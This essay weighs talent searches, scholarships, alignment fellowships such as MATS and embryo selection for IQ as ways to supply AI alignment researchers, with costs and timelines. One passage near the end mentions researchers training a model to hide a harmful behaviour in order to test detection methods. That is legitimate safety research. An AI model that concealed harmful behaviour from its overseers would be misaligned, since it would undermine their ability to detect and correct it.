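Tests also measure only ability that has already developed, and harder rounds can't solve that problem. Agarwal and Gaule cite a trial by Adajar, Duflo and colleagues with relatively strong seventh-graders in government schools in Tamil Nadu, in southern India. These pupils typically began with about as much mathematical knowledge as the median American seventh-grader, so an international cut-off would exclude almost all of them, including any who could have become exceptional with better teaching. A search for undiscovered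 talent would therefore have to compare children with others who had similar schooling, then teach the best of them for years before anyone could tell how able they were.

### A trial of advanced training

Previous research, including work by the economists David Card and Laura Giuliano, shows that special classes and programmes can improve the results of high-achieving pupils. But these usually need expert teachers and a group of similarly able children in the same place. Agarwal and Gaule describe a 16-year-old in the southern Philippines who would have to travel two or three days by ferry to attend national olympiad training. They wanted to know whether online teaching could also improve pupils' results.

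Their trial included 620 pupils from 44 mostly developing countries, in four groups that started between April 2023 and September 2024. National olympiad organisations nominated the pupils, typically from the top 20 in contests with 10,000 or more entrants. Three-quarters had a parent with a university degree, 95 percent had internet access at home, and more than half had travelled abroad for reasons other than competitions. The olympiad organisations had already noticed all of these pupils, and few can have lived much like Nasrin, so the trial tests training rather than ways of finding talent.

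Agarwal and Gaule randomly assigned half of the pupils to an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. Art of Problem Solving, an American company that has taught most recent members of the US IMO team, ran the course. Each week the pupils had a 90-minute text-based live class and homework with individual feedback. The other half got the company's textbook on the same material and a study plan. The trial therefore measured what teaching adds to a good book, not what it would do for a pupil without one. Both groups could take a specially written exam about 20 weeks after the start, and in most of the trial the top third won $500 each.

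Pupils assigned to the course scored 0.165 SD higher on average. On a normal curve, that would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The economists had registered this analysis in advance, so they could not have chosen it for its result.

The average is low partly because most pupils did little of the course. About half did a week's work or less, and only 15 percent, or fewer than 50 pupils, finished. Agarwal and Gaule estimated the gain from each month of work by dividing the effect of being offered the course by the extra work the offer produced, which averaged about one month. This avoids comparing pupils who finished with everyone else, which would be misleading because those who finished were probably keener to begin with. The estimated gain was roughly 0.15 SD per month, or about 0.66 SD for a pupil who completed the course.

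The larger figure requires more assumptions than the smaller one, namely that every month is equally useful and that pupils recorded as inactive gained nothing. The company's records mainly show who completed homework, so a pupil who followed the live classes but handed in nothing could count as inactive. If such pupils learned something, the true gain per month is smaller. A programme that persuaded the dropouts to stay might also produce a gain of less than 0.66 SD, since they might learn less than the pupils who stayed by choice.

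Another weakness is that about 40 percent of the pupils never took the exam, though absence was about equally common in both groups. Agarwal and Gaule gave absent pupils a score of zero, reasoning that they had not demonstrated any mastery. The effect remained statistically significant when they instead assumed that these pupils would have scored at the comparison group's 25th percentile or median, but fell just short of significance at the 75th percentile. They did not report a stricter calculation of the possible range because it would be wide and could include negative effects. The course probably helped, but its average effect is less certain than a trial of 620 pupils might suggest.

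A little evidence also comes from outside the exam, because 39 of the pupils competed in the next IMO. Pupils assigned to the course were no more likely to reach the IMO, but those who did scored 2.83 points higher on combinatorics than the other contestants from the trial, who averaged 5.96. They did no better in the rest of the contest. A course in combinatorics should produce this pattern, but with about twenty contestants in each group, the results could change a good deal if the trial were repeated.

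### Who gained from the course

Agarwal and Gaule had expected the course to help most where good training was scarce. The table shows its estimated effect on different groups of pupils, in standard deviations. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the course helped both groups equally.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Probability |
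|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below the median on the entry test | 0.254 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| In the capital or elsewhere | 0.269 | 0.048 | 0.17 |
| Country strong or weak at the IMO | 0.196 | 0.093 | 0.52 |

All three differences go against the economists' expectation. They state in their introduction that gains were larger in capitals and in countries with stronger traditions of advanced training, but these two differences could easily be due to chance. The difference by entry score is more suggestive. The safer conclusion is that the trial gives no sign that free online teaching helps isolated pupils catch up. This is disappointing for the lost-Einstein proposal, because Kevin is the kind of pupil such a course should help.

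It was also hard to predict who would stay. Everything the economists knew about the pupils, including entry scores, sex and family background, explained only about 9 percent of the variation in how long they remained active. Pupils with higher entry scores stayed active somewhat longer, and girls stayed active about two weeks less than boys. Agarwal and Gaule therefore suggest giving many pupils a chance and then spending more on those who keep working.

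That would probably save money, although the trial did not test it. But a pupil may stop because the problems bore her, because she has school exams, or because her family needs her to work, and the homework records look the same in each case. A programme that treated all three as a lack of persistence might lose some of the people the proposal is meant to help, because of the same obstacles that had held them back before.

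### Do more discoveries follow?

It is too early to tell whether higher marks in combinatorics will lead to research careers. The first pupils started the course in 2023 at about sixteen, so few are likely to have finished a first degree. What they learned might help them into a better university and then a doctorate, or into a job in finance. Even if the economists follow all 620 pupils for decades, they may learn little about the course's effect on major discoveries. The figures in the 2024 draft imply that roughly 1 in 370 olympiad medallists wins a major prize, so each half of the trial might produce one winner or none.

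None of these studies shows that finding and helping gifted young people causes more discoveries. Agarwal and colleagues say in the 2024 draft that it is still unclear whether success in olympiads contributes to later achievement or only predicts it. Training for a contest might teach skills useful in research, and a medal might bring confidence or a scholarship. But IMO contestants who narrowly won a medal did about as well later as those who narrowly missed one, so awarding more medals would probably do little to increase later achievement.

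The draft cites some evidence about earlier steps. Diana Moreira found that an honourable mention in Brazil's mathematics olympiad raised the confidence of the winners and other pupils at their schools. Other research suggests that summer programmes at leading institutions can encourage young people to choose scientific careers, though they cost a lot per student. The American study of children who moved comes closest to showing that a change in circumstances can produce more inventors, but those children spent years growing up in a different city, and nobody had selected them for their talent.

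A funder with more good applicants than scholarships could learn more by choosing among equally qualified applicants by lottery, then comparing the careers of those who won scholarships with those who didn't. Doctorates and published papers would be more practical measures than prizes, and the first useful results might take about ten years. For alignment, the study would also have to record which subject each person chose. Agarwal and colleagues present Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, olympiad alumni who were all on OpenAI's founding team, as success stories, but someone who fears superintelligence might not see their careers that way.

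## Would these people do alignment research, and could the field use them?

People worried about AI have run summer camps for gifted teenagers for more than a decade. SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, spends two weeks teaching high-school students quantitative and practical reasoning. It cost about $90,000 in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and nearly all its instructors were volunteers. One of them was Andrew Critch, then a research fellow at MIRI.

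Open Philanthropy later recommended larger grants for SPARC, first $560,000 over two years and then, in 2022, $700,000 over another two. According to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022), Open Philanthropy believed the camp could encourage students to pursue ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. In 2024 it added $180,000, which Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) calls an "exit grant". ESPR, a sister camp in Europe, each year takes about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19, and EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* mentions IMO gold medallists among past participants. Open Philanthropy recommended $340,000 for two years of ESPR, or about $4,250 per student.

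The Atlas Fellowship was far more expensive. It brought high-school students to Berkeley, California, for eleven days of classes on subjects such as AI and reasoning, and in its first year it offered scholarships of $50,000. Open Philanthropy granted it $5 million in March 2022 and $1.8 million that December. The Future Fund gave it another $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. That fund was financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the same year. If Atlas spent all these grants on its 111 fellows of 2022 and the 100 places it offered in 2023, each fellow cost about $56,000. *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each*, a forum post, asked why Atlas needed such large scholarships when SPARC and ESPR already attracted talented students. Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023.

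Atlas closed that November. In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), its co-founder wrote that it had succeeded less than he first hoped, and that funders were unlikely to pay for the hundreds of students a year he had hoped to reach. He and other staff also expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves. If AI is advancing quickly, an adult who can start now may be more useful than a seventeen-year-old who needs years of study first.

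The closing letter mentions a thorough evaluation of the programme's impact but gives no figures. The rest of the site includes testimonials, one of them from a fellow who helped develop a proposal for an international AI verification agency, but doesn't report how many fellows entered alignment research. A count would mean little yet, since someone who was 17 in 2022 is now about 21. In 2023 Atlas offered up to 100 finalists $1,000 and a book instead of the full fellowship, and these finalists could serve as a comparison group. Following both groups for ten years would give some idea of whether the camp changed the fellows' careers, provided the finalists were nearly as able.

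Few of these students were lost Einsteins. Atlas Fellowship complained in its 2022 launch post that much of the world's talent was stuck in high school, taking up rowing to get into Harvard. Such students already have adults who know they are clever. Atlas did encourage applicants from unusual backgrounds, and those without medals or test scores could prove themselves on logic puzzles. But they had to hear about the fellowship and complete a five-hour application in English. Nasrin, whose school on the river island stops at the fifth year, would have had little chance of doing either.

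### Where olympiad medallists work now

Olympiad medallists without a camp or a mentor to suggest alignment mostly go into universities, software and finance. The investor Deedy Das wrote a program to search the web for about 18,000 medallists in mathematics, informatics or physics from the past 25 years. He traced about half of them, according to *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Of those who had graduated, 36 percent were in academia, 22 percent were in software and technology, 12 percent were in finance, and another 5 percent had founded companies. Google employed 6 percent of the people he traced. He also found 47 medallists at the trading firm Jane Street, 38 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic.

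These figures have large gaps. Das said he found Chinese names very hard to trace, so medallists from China, the most successful country in the IMO's history, barely appear. The researcher Kareem Carr pointed out that successful people are also easier to find online. Still, the pattern is similar in an older, better-documented group. Of the 2,785 people who won IMO medals between 1986 and 2005, at least 1,080 became academics. Among the others with identifiable jobs, more than half worked in computing and nearly a quarter in economics, business or finance.

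听雨 also describes a tally, by a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, of the careers of Chinese and American IMO contestants from 2006 to 2016. Of 43 Chinese contestants, 39 earned doctorates. Twenty went into academia, seven joined quantitative trading funds and five joined technology companies. The Chinese contestants who went into trading all finished a doctorate first, whereas Americans who left academia took jobs straight after their first degree. An alignment organisation would therefore have several more years to reach a Chinese contestant than an American one.

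The pull of industry seems to be growing. According to xquant's blog post *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, 75 to 95 percent of each year's IMO gold medallists in the late 1990s went on to doctorates, compared with 60 to 80 percent by the early 2010s. The blogger's best guess is that jobs in technology and finance have become more attractive. A reader who had competed in three olympiads commented that trading firms sponsor everything in mathematics and informatics and tell contestants to apply once they reach university. Bell and colleagues argue that contact with inventors leads children to become inventors, and contact with trading firms may well influence olympiad contestants' careers in the same way.

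AI companies also recruit from this group. In a later instalment, xquant reported that OpenAI was among the top four companies hiring IMO gold medallists. Alex Wei, who won a gold medal in the informatics olympiad, led the OpenAI project whose model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Three former IMO medallists graded each of the model's proofs. Job advertisements apparently offered other medallists up to $65 an hour to write proofs for training AI models.

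### What an ordinary scholarship would supply

Suppose a donor pays for Temur, the Uzbek medallist who maintains a bank's software, to study at MIT, which now attracts about half of each year's IMO gold medallists. He learns machine learning there, and in his third year he can apply to a trading firm, a company building more powerful models or a small alignment group. All three want much the same skills. The scholarship gives him more options but no reason to choose alignment, and the trading firm and the model company may pay better.

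The direct effect on AI could be small either way. The 53 medallists whom Das found at OpenAI and Anthropic are about 0.6 percent of those he traced. If a scholarship produced 1,000 more people whose careers followed the same pattern as the whole traced group, about six would work at one of those companies. Some of the six might do alignment research, since both companies employ alignment researchers, but Das's count doesn't separate them from other employees. The share is probably higher among younger medallists, because many of those he traced chose careers before these companies existed.

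Someone who fears superintelligence will want to know how much difference each extra person makes. If OpenAI would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, Temur speeds up AI development only slightly. An extra applicant also adds little to an alignment group with one vacancy and a long list of strong applicants. A general scholarship helps alignment most if alignment groups are short of able people and AI companies are not. The second condition is doubtful, because AI companies compete hard for able people. A donor could make a scholarship more likely to help alignment by choosing students who already want to work on it, or by paying for alignment jobs as well as degrees.

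### Is the field short of people or of places?

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. It says its purpose is to solve the "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research, but it turns away most applicants. The table shows the summer 2026 numbers from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its selection process.

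| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS had no place for 63 of the people its mentors ranked, and put them on a waiting list. By the mentors' standards, it could have taken about 50% more fellows, which is good evidence of a shortage of places. It's harder to judge the other 2,014 applicants, because a mentor with room for one or two fellows has little reason to rank a tenth choice, even a good one.

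There is also evidence of a shortage of outstanding people. MATS (2026) compared mentors' ratings of fellows across four earlier cohorts. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and about 25 to 35 percent of fellows counted as high quality, even after the selection process changed. MATS concludes that quality depends more on who applies than on how it chooses among them. Part of the stability may come from mentors judging each fellow against others they have known, which would keep ratings level even if fellows improved. Still, a programme could well have too many competent applicants and too few exceptional ones. A talent search would then help by finding exceptional people, since more competent applicants would only lengthen the queue.

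It is hard to add mentors quickly. MATS has about 100 mentors for roughly 120 fellows, so training 1,000 newcomers at once at the same ratio would take about 800 mentors. By one estimate, technical AI safety had only about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, and another 500 people worked on governance and other non-technical questions. Larger groups would leave mentors with less time for each person, but beginners could first learn much of the necessary mathematics and programming from ordinary university teachers.

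Jobs could run short too. By the same estimate, the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, so it added about 230 full-time posts a year. Two MATS cohorts of 120 fellows each could fill all of them. Growth may have been faster since 2025, and some fellows go back to a degree or a job they already had, so this doesn't prove that trained people outnumber vacancies. But a donor who finds 200 more people like Temur each year should probably expect to pay their salaries as well.

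MATS asked its alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may mostly help one candidate get a job ahead of another.

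### Who gets through the selection

Most of the places are for experimental work on existing AI models. Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had selected the empirical track, although applicants could choose several tracks and 36 had selected theory. For the empirical track, MATS calculated a score for each applicant:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

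Half of the mark for technical execution was for machine-learning engineering, 30 percent for software engineering and 20 percent for mathematics. Technical execution made up 35 percent of the total mark, so mathematics made up 7 percent. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was in an adjacent subject, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

Suppose Temur applies with a student paper on combinatorics. He gets 6 out of 10 for research, 2 for machine learning, 8 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Combinatorics counts as distant, so his research mark falls to 3.6, and his total is 4.7. An American graduate has an equally good paper on AI safety and gets 7 for machine learning, 6 for software, 6 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Her total is 6.3. The subject of their papers accounts for about three-quarters of the difference.

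This is a reasonable way to choose people who can be useful within a fellowship of about ten weeks, but a poor way to find those who could be excellent after two years of training. References raise a similar problem, because MATS found that those from people at AI safety organisations best predicted selection, and Temur's manager at the bank can't write one. So the field has its own version of the exposure problem, since it helps to know an alignment researcher already. Mentors who study the internal workings of AI models would suit Temur better than the general formula suggests, because they give much more weight to mathematics.

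The application figures do not show where applicants live, so we can't tell how many from poor countries are lost at each stage. The autumn 2026 programme takes place mainly in Berkeley and London, which would be difficult for someone like Temur, who has a sick father at home. ILINA in Kenya, AI Safety South Africa and Condor Camp in Latin America offer training closer to home for people in his position. A year of local study followed by work with a remote mentor might suit him better than travelling to Berkeley.

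### Would brilliant outsiders do good work?

Yudkowsky doubts that talent from other fields would help much even with enough mentors and jobs. In the list of obstacles on MIRI's website, he argued that a funder can't pay proven geniuses $5 million each to switch to alignment and expect great work from them.

Yudkowsky thinks people who become known as geniuses in fields like mathematics may not do equally well in alignment. Experts can check a mathematical proof, so a gifted student quickly learns when she is wrong, and everyone can see when she is right. In alignment, a failed attempt cannot be repeated. He also suspects that people who chose a field where brilliance is easy to recognise did not ask where humanity most needed it. As newcomers to alignment, they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad. Funders couldn't tell either, so they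 might pay for years of impressive work on the wrong problem.

Olympiads are an extreme case of the conditions he describes, because contestants get a mark within days. Some researchers who share Yudkowsky's worries complain that clever people have already joined the field without understanding the problem and that, as a result, most newcomers of the past decade have worked on whatever was easiest to study.

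The MATS data offer a little support. A standard coding test predicted who got into the programme but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Everything in the applications together explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. But mentors rated only the people MATS admitted. If weak programmers rarely get in, programming ability can't explain much of the difference between those who do. The ratings are also a doubtful measure of good alignment work, because they mostly reflect one overall impression of the fellow and, if Yudkowsky is right, many mentors can't recognise good work.

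His argument is strongest against hiring established stars. A fifty-year-old professor has a reputation to protect and habits that have worked for decades, and may turn alignment into a version of the subject she already knows, while a nineteen-year-old student has less to unlearn. Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people, especially those still in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, have a better chance of making core contributions than someone picked at random, although he didn't say the chance was high. A talent search would look for people like these.

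Training people young only helps if somebody can teach them to judge ideas that can't be tested. Atlas and SPARC both taught reasoning, but being good at reasoning about puzzles and prediction markets may not carry over to superintelligence. A search might also look for different evidence of talent. Nasrin's work on the ferry's delays is closer to research than an olympiad exam is, because nobody set her the problem or could mark her answer. But a funder would find it much harder to compare with the achievements of 10,000 other children.

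Another reply is that much alignment research no longer fits Yudkowsky's description. Researchers can train a model to hide a harmful behavior and then check whether a new method detects it. A newcomer who makes a mistake in this work will usually find out, and an experienced mentor can divide the work into well-defined problems. Temur might need a year of studying machine learning for this rather than a rare gift for philosophy, though AI systems might take over most of the experiments before he finishes.

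Yudkowsky could answer that a method that works on today's models may fail on a superintelligence, and that experiments on those models can't show whether it will. How useful the recruits would be depends mainly on whether researchers can solve alignment by experimenting on weaker systems.

A middle position is that not everyone has to understand the whole problem. In most sciences, many researchers produce results of modest value and a few people notice which ones matter. Alignment might work the same way if those few could recognise an important result by an unknown mathematician in Tashkent. But they would have to read a lot of weak work to find it, and experienced people in the field already have little time to spare.

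Yudkowsky had more hope in credibly promising large rewards, paid after someone has done good work, separately from any bets on people who might do it later. Funders wouldn't need to predict who will succeed, but they would still need judges who can recognise success. The approach also favours people who can afford to work unpaid for years, which Temur cannot.

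## Is finding talent cheaper and faster than enhancing it?

A scholarship programme run by Agarwal and Gaule's Global Talent Fund gives some idea of what it costs to help known talent. The programme, Backing Invisible Geniuses (BIG), pays for olympiad medallists to take an undergraduate degree at a leading university, usually in Britain. The first 30 scholars started in 2024 and another 47 in 2025. In April 2026 the trading firm XTX Markets (2026) promised the Fund $40 million, enough for 150 more scholars in three yearly groups of 50.

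The current scholars come from 32 countries, and more than 80 percent of them study at Oxford or Cambridge. A third of the students who began mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 2025 hold one of the scholarships. Roughly one in four recent IMO gold medallists has applied to or joined the programme.

The University of Warwick's *GTF BIG (Backing Invisible Geniuses) Scholarship Programme* requires applicants to have a medal from one of six international olympiads, an offer of admission and a case for financial support. Temur could have applied at eighteen, but Nasrin could not because she has never entered an olympiad. Some of the XTX money will go to national olympiads, which might one day reach a child like her, but the scholarships are for underused talent.

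The Fund's founders claim in an essay for the Center for Global Development that their programme also benefits pupils who never receive a scholarship. They say, without giving numbers, that more pupils took an interest in their preparatory courses after they announced the programme, which suggests that a realistic chance of studying abroad makes younger pupils work harder.

### What one scholar costs

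Dividing $40 million by 150 gives about $267,000 per scholar. This is a maximum, because the same money also pays for olympiad grants in dozens of countries, research on talent, an annual conference and a summer school.

Warwick's terms allow a rough check. A scholar there gets three years' tuition at the overseas rate, £13,000 a year to live on and £2,000 a year for travel and other opportunities. The last two items come to £45,000 over three years. If we assume that tuition is £35,000 a year and a pound is worth $1.35, the whole scholarship costs £150,000, or about $200,000. At that price, 150 scholarships would cost about $30 million, leaving $10 million for everything else.

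Few programmes for gifted students publish a cost per person, but one can be estimated for Gates Cambridge, which funds postgraduates from outside Britain. After School Africa reports that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation gave $210 million to create it. The gift was an endowment, so the programme can spend the returns and keep the capital. If it spends 4 percent of the original sum each year, or $8.4 million, the 68 scholars chosen in 2026 cost about $124,000 each, and more if the endowment has grown. Dividing the whole gift by the 2,299 scholarships awarded since 2001, a total reported in the University of Cambridge's *Gates Cambridge Class of 2026* (2026), gives only $91,000 each, but that treats the capital as spent. Gates Cambridge scholars already have a degree, so they are closer to doing research.

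An endowment suits a donor who expects the need to last. The XTX gift, invested on the same terms, would support about six BIG scholars a year indefinitely. Spending it on three groups instead produces 150 scholars by 2028, which makes more sense for a donor who thinks advanced AI may arrive in the 2030s.

### From scholars to alignment researchers

A donor who cares only about alignment needs to know the cost per alignment researcher, which depends mostly on the conversion rate. The table applies two rates to the XTX gift. The last column is for the case where half of the researchers would have entered the field without a scholarship. These rates are all assumptions, and the first BIG scholars will not finish a three-year degree until 2027.

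| Share entering alignment | Researchers out of 150 | Cost per researcher | Cost if half would have entered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | $2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| 1% | 1.5 | $27 million | $53 million |

Ten percent looks optimistic for a scholarship that gives students no particular reason to choose alignment. Only about 0.6 percent of the medallists Deedy Das traced worked at OpenAI or Anthropic in any role. Younger medallists may be more interested in alignment, but without an effort to recruit them, 1 percent seems a safer guess.

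How much a scholarship adds probably varies a good deal among scholars, because some would have succeeded anyway. A gold medallist who doesn't get a BIG scholarship may well go to MIT instead, while a bronze medallist from a poor country has fewer alternatives. The Fund's requirement of financial need helps it select people with fewer alternatives. It could do more by giving preference to applicants without another funded offer, although some of its most impressive scholars would then go elsewhere.

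Charging the whole $40 million to alignment is a little unfair. If 148 scholars go into mathematics, medicine or engineering, their work has value too, and XTX never said it was trying to produce alignment researchers. For a donor who does have that aim, adding to a scholarship that someone else has already funded looks far cheaper. ESPR, the European summer camp, costs about $4,250 per student, so sending all 150 scholars to a similar camp would cost about $640,000. If that raised the share entering alignment from 1 to 2 percent, each extra researcher would cost about $425,000. Even if it raised the share by only a tenth of a percentage point, each extra researcher would cost about $4.3 million, well below the $27 million per researcher for a general scholarship at the 1 percent rate.

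This calculation assumes that the camp changes minds, for which there is little evidence, and that the field has mentors and salaries for the people the camp persuades. Still, it suggests that people worried about AI should hesitate before setting up another general scholarship. They might do better to offer alignment courses, summer research posts or a paid first job to scholars the Global Talent Fund has already found.

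### The price of a cleverer child

Parents can already buy embryo selection for IQ, at prices that vary widely. Nucleus Genomics charged $5,999 when it launched its service in 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. A woman interviewed for CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid Nucleus about $10,000. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) puts the price of screening at up to $50,000, plus thousands more for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which a fertile couple would not otherwise need.

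In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize" an embryo's DNA for 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's technical document gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who don't use the test would get an average embryo, so the expected benefit of choosing the highest-scoring one is half the gap, or about 7 points. With five embryos, the expected benefit is about 5 points.

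These figures follow from how much the score can predict. If half of the variation in IQ lies within families, siblings differ with a standard deviation of 15/√2, or about 10.6 points. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 percent of the variation between siblings. The predictions for a couple's embryos would then have a standard deviation of √0.19 × 10.6, or 4.62 points. On average, the highest of ten random draws from a normal curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five is 1.16 above it. The expected gains are therefore:

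Ten embryos: 1.54 × 4.62 = 7.1 points

Five embryos: 1.16 × 4.62 = 5.4 points

A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated gains of only about 3 and 2.5 points. By the same formula, gaining 2.5 points from five embryos requires a genetic score that explains about 4 percent of the variation between siblings. So most of the disagreement over the size of the gain is about whether genetic scores have improved from explaining 4 percent of that variation to explaining 19 percent.

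It may have, since the newer score draws on genetic data from about 500,000 people. But Nucleus tested it on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, so it may work less well for other families. The "IQ" measure is a verbal and numerical reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and the 19 percent includes an upward adjustment for that test's unreliability. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) adds that a couple usually has only a few viable embryos, so a batch of ten is a generous example.

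The American advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately pick out the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides could be partly right, because a score that leaves 81 percent of the variation between siblings unexplained will often rank the wrong embryo first, even if choosing by it raises IQ on average. The main American society of fertility doctors says that clinics should not use this kind of screening for now.

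Suppose average couples pay $50,000 per child for embryo selection, ignoring the cost of IVF. Without selection, about 1 child in 741 would have an IQ above 145. If selection added 7 points, about 1 in 220 would, or one additional person above 145 for every 315 children, at a cost of about $16 million. If it added only 3 points, each additional person would require about 900 children and $46 million. The cost would be considerably lower if the parents were much smarter than average or paid Nucleus's launch price. The other children would also gain a few points. By comparison, BIG pays at most $267,000 for someone who already has an olympiad medal.

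Defenders of enhancement can reasonably reply that parents pay for embryo selection, mostly because they want healthy children, so the additional clever people cost a philanthropist nothing. A donor would pay only to improve the technology or make it arrive sooner.

Choosing from more embryos soon adds little. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of about 6 IQ points with ten embryos, 10.5 with a hundred and 11.5 with two hundred. Producing people at or above genius level would take a stronger method. One idea is to grow eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, which would remove the limit on how many eggs a woman can provide. Scientists might then select among cells over several generations without waiting for a child to grow up, combine the most favourable chromosomes, or make many edits to one cell's genes.

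Nobody has a reliable budget for turning these ideas into a safe treatment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $2–4 million round might pay for early studies, but that is only what one funder was willing to spend. Nucleus alone has raised about $32 million from investors. Commercial money helps the field, but a donation changes little if companies would develop the same methods anyway to prevent disease. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's case for donations is strongest for work that companies neglect because it is too ambitious or too far from a product.

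Any estimate of the cost per alignment researcher relies on guesses for both proposals. The children selected with Nucleus's scores are still babies, so their IQs are unknown, and nobody knows what share of enhanced adults or BIG scholars would choose to work on alignment. But a scholarship has a known price, and its recipients have already demonstrated their ability.

### Four starting points in 2027

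The dates are easier to estimate than the costs. Suppose a donor decides in 2027 to fund training for adults with technical degrees, university degrees for 18-year-olds, or embryo selection. An adult like Temur might need about a year to learn machine learning. An 18-year-old would first take a three-year degree. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would be born by 2028 and turn 18 in 2046.

The table assumes that people who need a doctorate start it immediately and finish in four years, which is faster than many manage. Of the IMO contestants who earned mathematics doctorates, 90 percent did so within 13 years, so the last column adds 13 years to the date when each younger group turns eighteen. The table also includes a child of eleven, to represent an early search for people like Nasrin, and a child born in 2038, after an assumed ten years of work on stronger methods.

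| Group | Ready for supervised research | Earliest doctorate | 90 percent of doctorates finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with technical degrees | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| Scholars aged 18 | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 |
| Children aged 11 | 2037 | 2041 | 2047 |
| Children from embryos selected in 2027 | 2049 | 2053 | 2059 |
| Children born in 2038 after stronger selection or editing | 2059 | 2063 | 2069 |

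Not everyone needs a doctorate to do useful alignment research, so the first column may matter most. Some gifted children start university at fifteen, which would bring the dates forward by about three years, whether for Nasrin or for a child selected as an embryo. But first-rate researchers usually need some years of experience before they can direct other people's work, so people in every group could lead the field only later.

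NPR reported in May 2026 that embryo-screening companies had helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. A baby born in 2026 could finish a first degree in 2047. The parents were choosing for many reasons, often to avoid a disease. With so few children, a gain of a few IQ points would probably add no more than one or two exceptional researchers.

### Changing adult brains

A treatment that made adults more intelligent would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Someone who had worked on alignment for ten years could take it and return to the same problem a year later. Treating people like this would also avoid most of the attrition between birth and a research career, because they would already have the training and the desire to do the work.

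No such treatment for adults exists, and Benson-Tilsen, who would welcome one, doubts that it would arrive sooner than enhanced children. Researchers can find the genes associated with intelligence by studying millions of existing people. To learn how to enhance an adult brain, they would have to try an intervention on volunteers, wait months or years, and then test them, with no good animal model to speed up the work. He also points out that adult brains are less flexible than children's and that the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. Brain implants might need several tenfold increases in the number of electrodes, and each increase could take years.

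He thinks the work would probably take decades unless somebody funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This is one advocate's judgement, and he has worked mostly on the rival method, but nobody has a convincing schedule for a faster route. A donor could reasonably fund exploratory research on adults without counting on it to succeed.

If an enhancement treatment appeared, a talent search would become more useful. The people who gained most from the treatment might be those who were already very good, and more of them would already be working on alignment if somebody had been recruiting since 2027.

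### How much time is there?

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by about two decades. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and its median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, expected it in 2047.

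These forecasts are for different things. An AI that does research could transform the field without being able to do every other job. The Institute asked about systems that outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

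If AGI comes in October 2032, Temur will have had about four years in alignment, and the scholars of 2027 about two. Nasrin will be sixteen and the selected children about four. If it comes in 2050, Temur will have had two decades and Nasrin more than ten years, but the selected children will have just finished a first degree. Children born in 2038 using the stronger methods will be twelve. So on the slow forecast, enhancement barely produces researchers in time, and only through the weak form of selection sold now.

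The wait may also make recruits less useful even before AGI arrives, because AI systems may take over some of the work they would have done. AI systems already do some alignment research, as Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described in August 2026. The following month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. By 2030, a new graduate who can run experiments competently may add little.

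It is less clear that AI can replace good judgement about which experiments to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and newer models may do better. Still, these cases suggest that the field may come to need people who can tell whether a result is right more than people who can carry out a plan.

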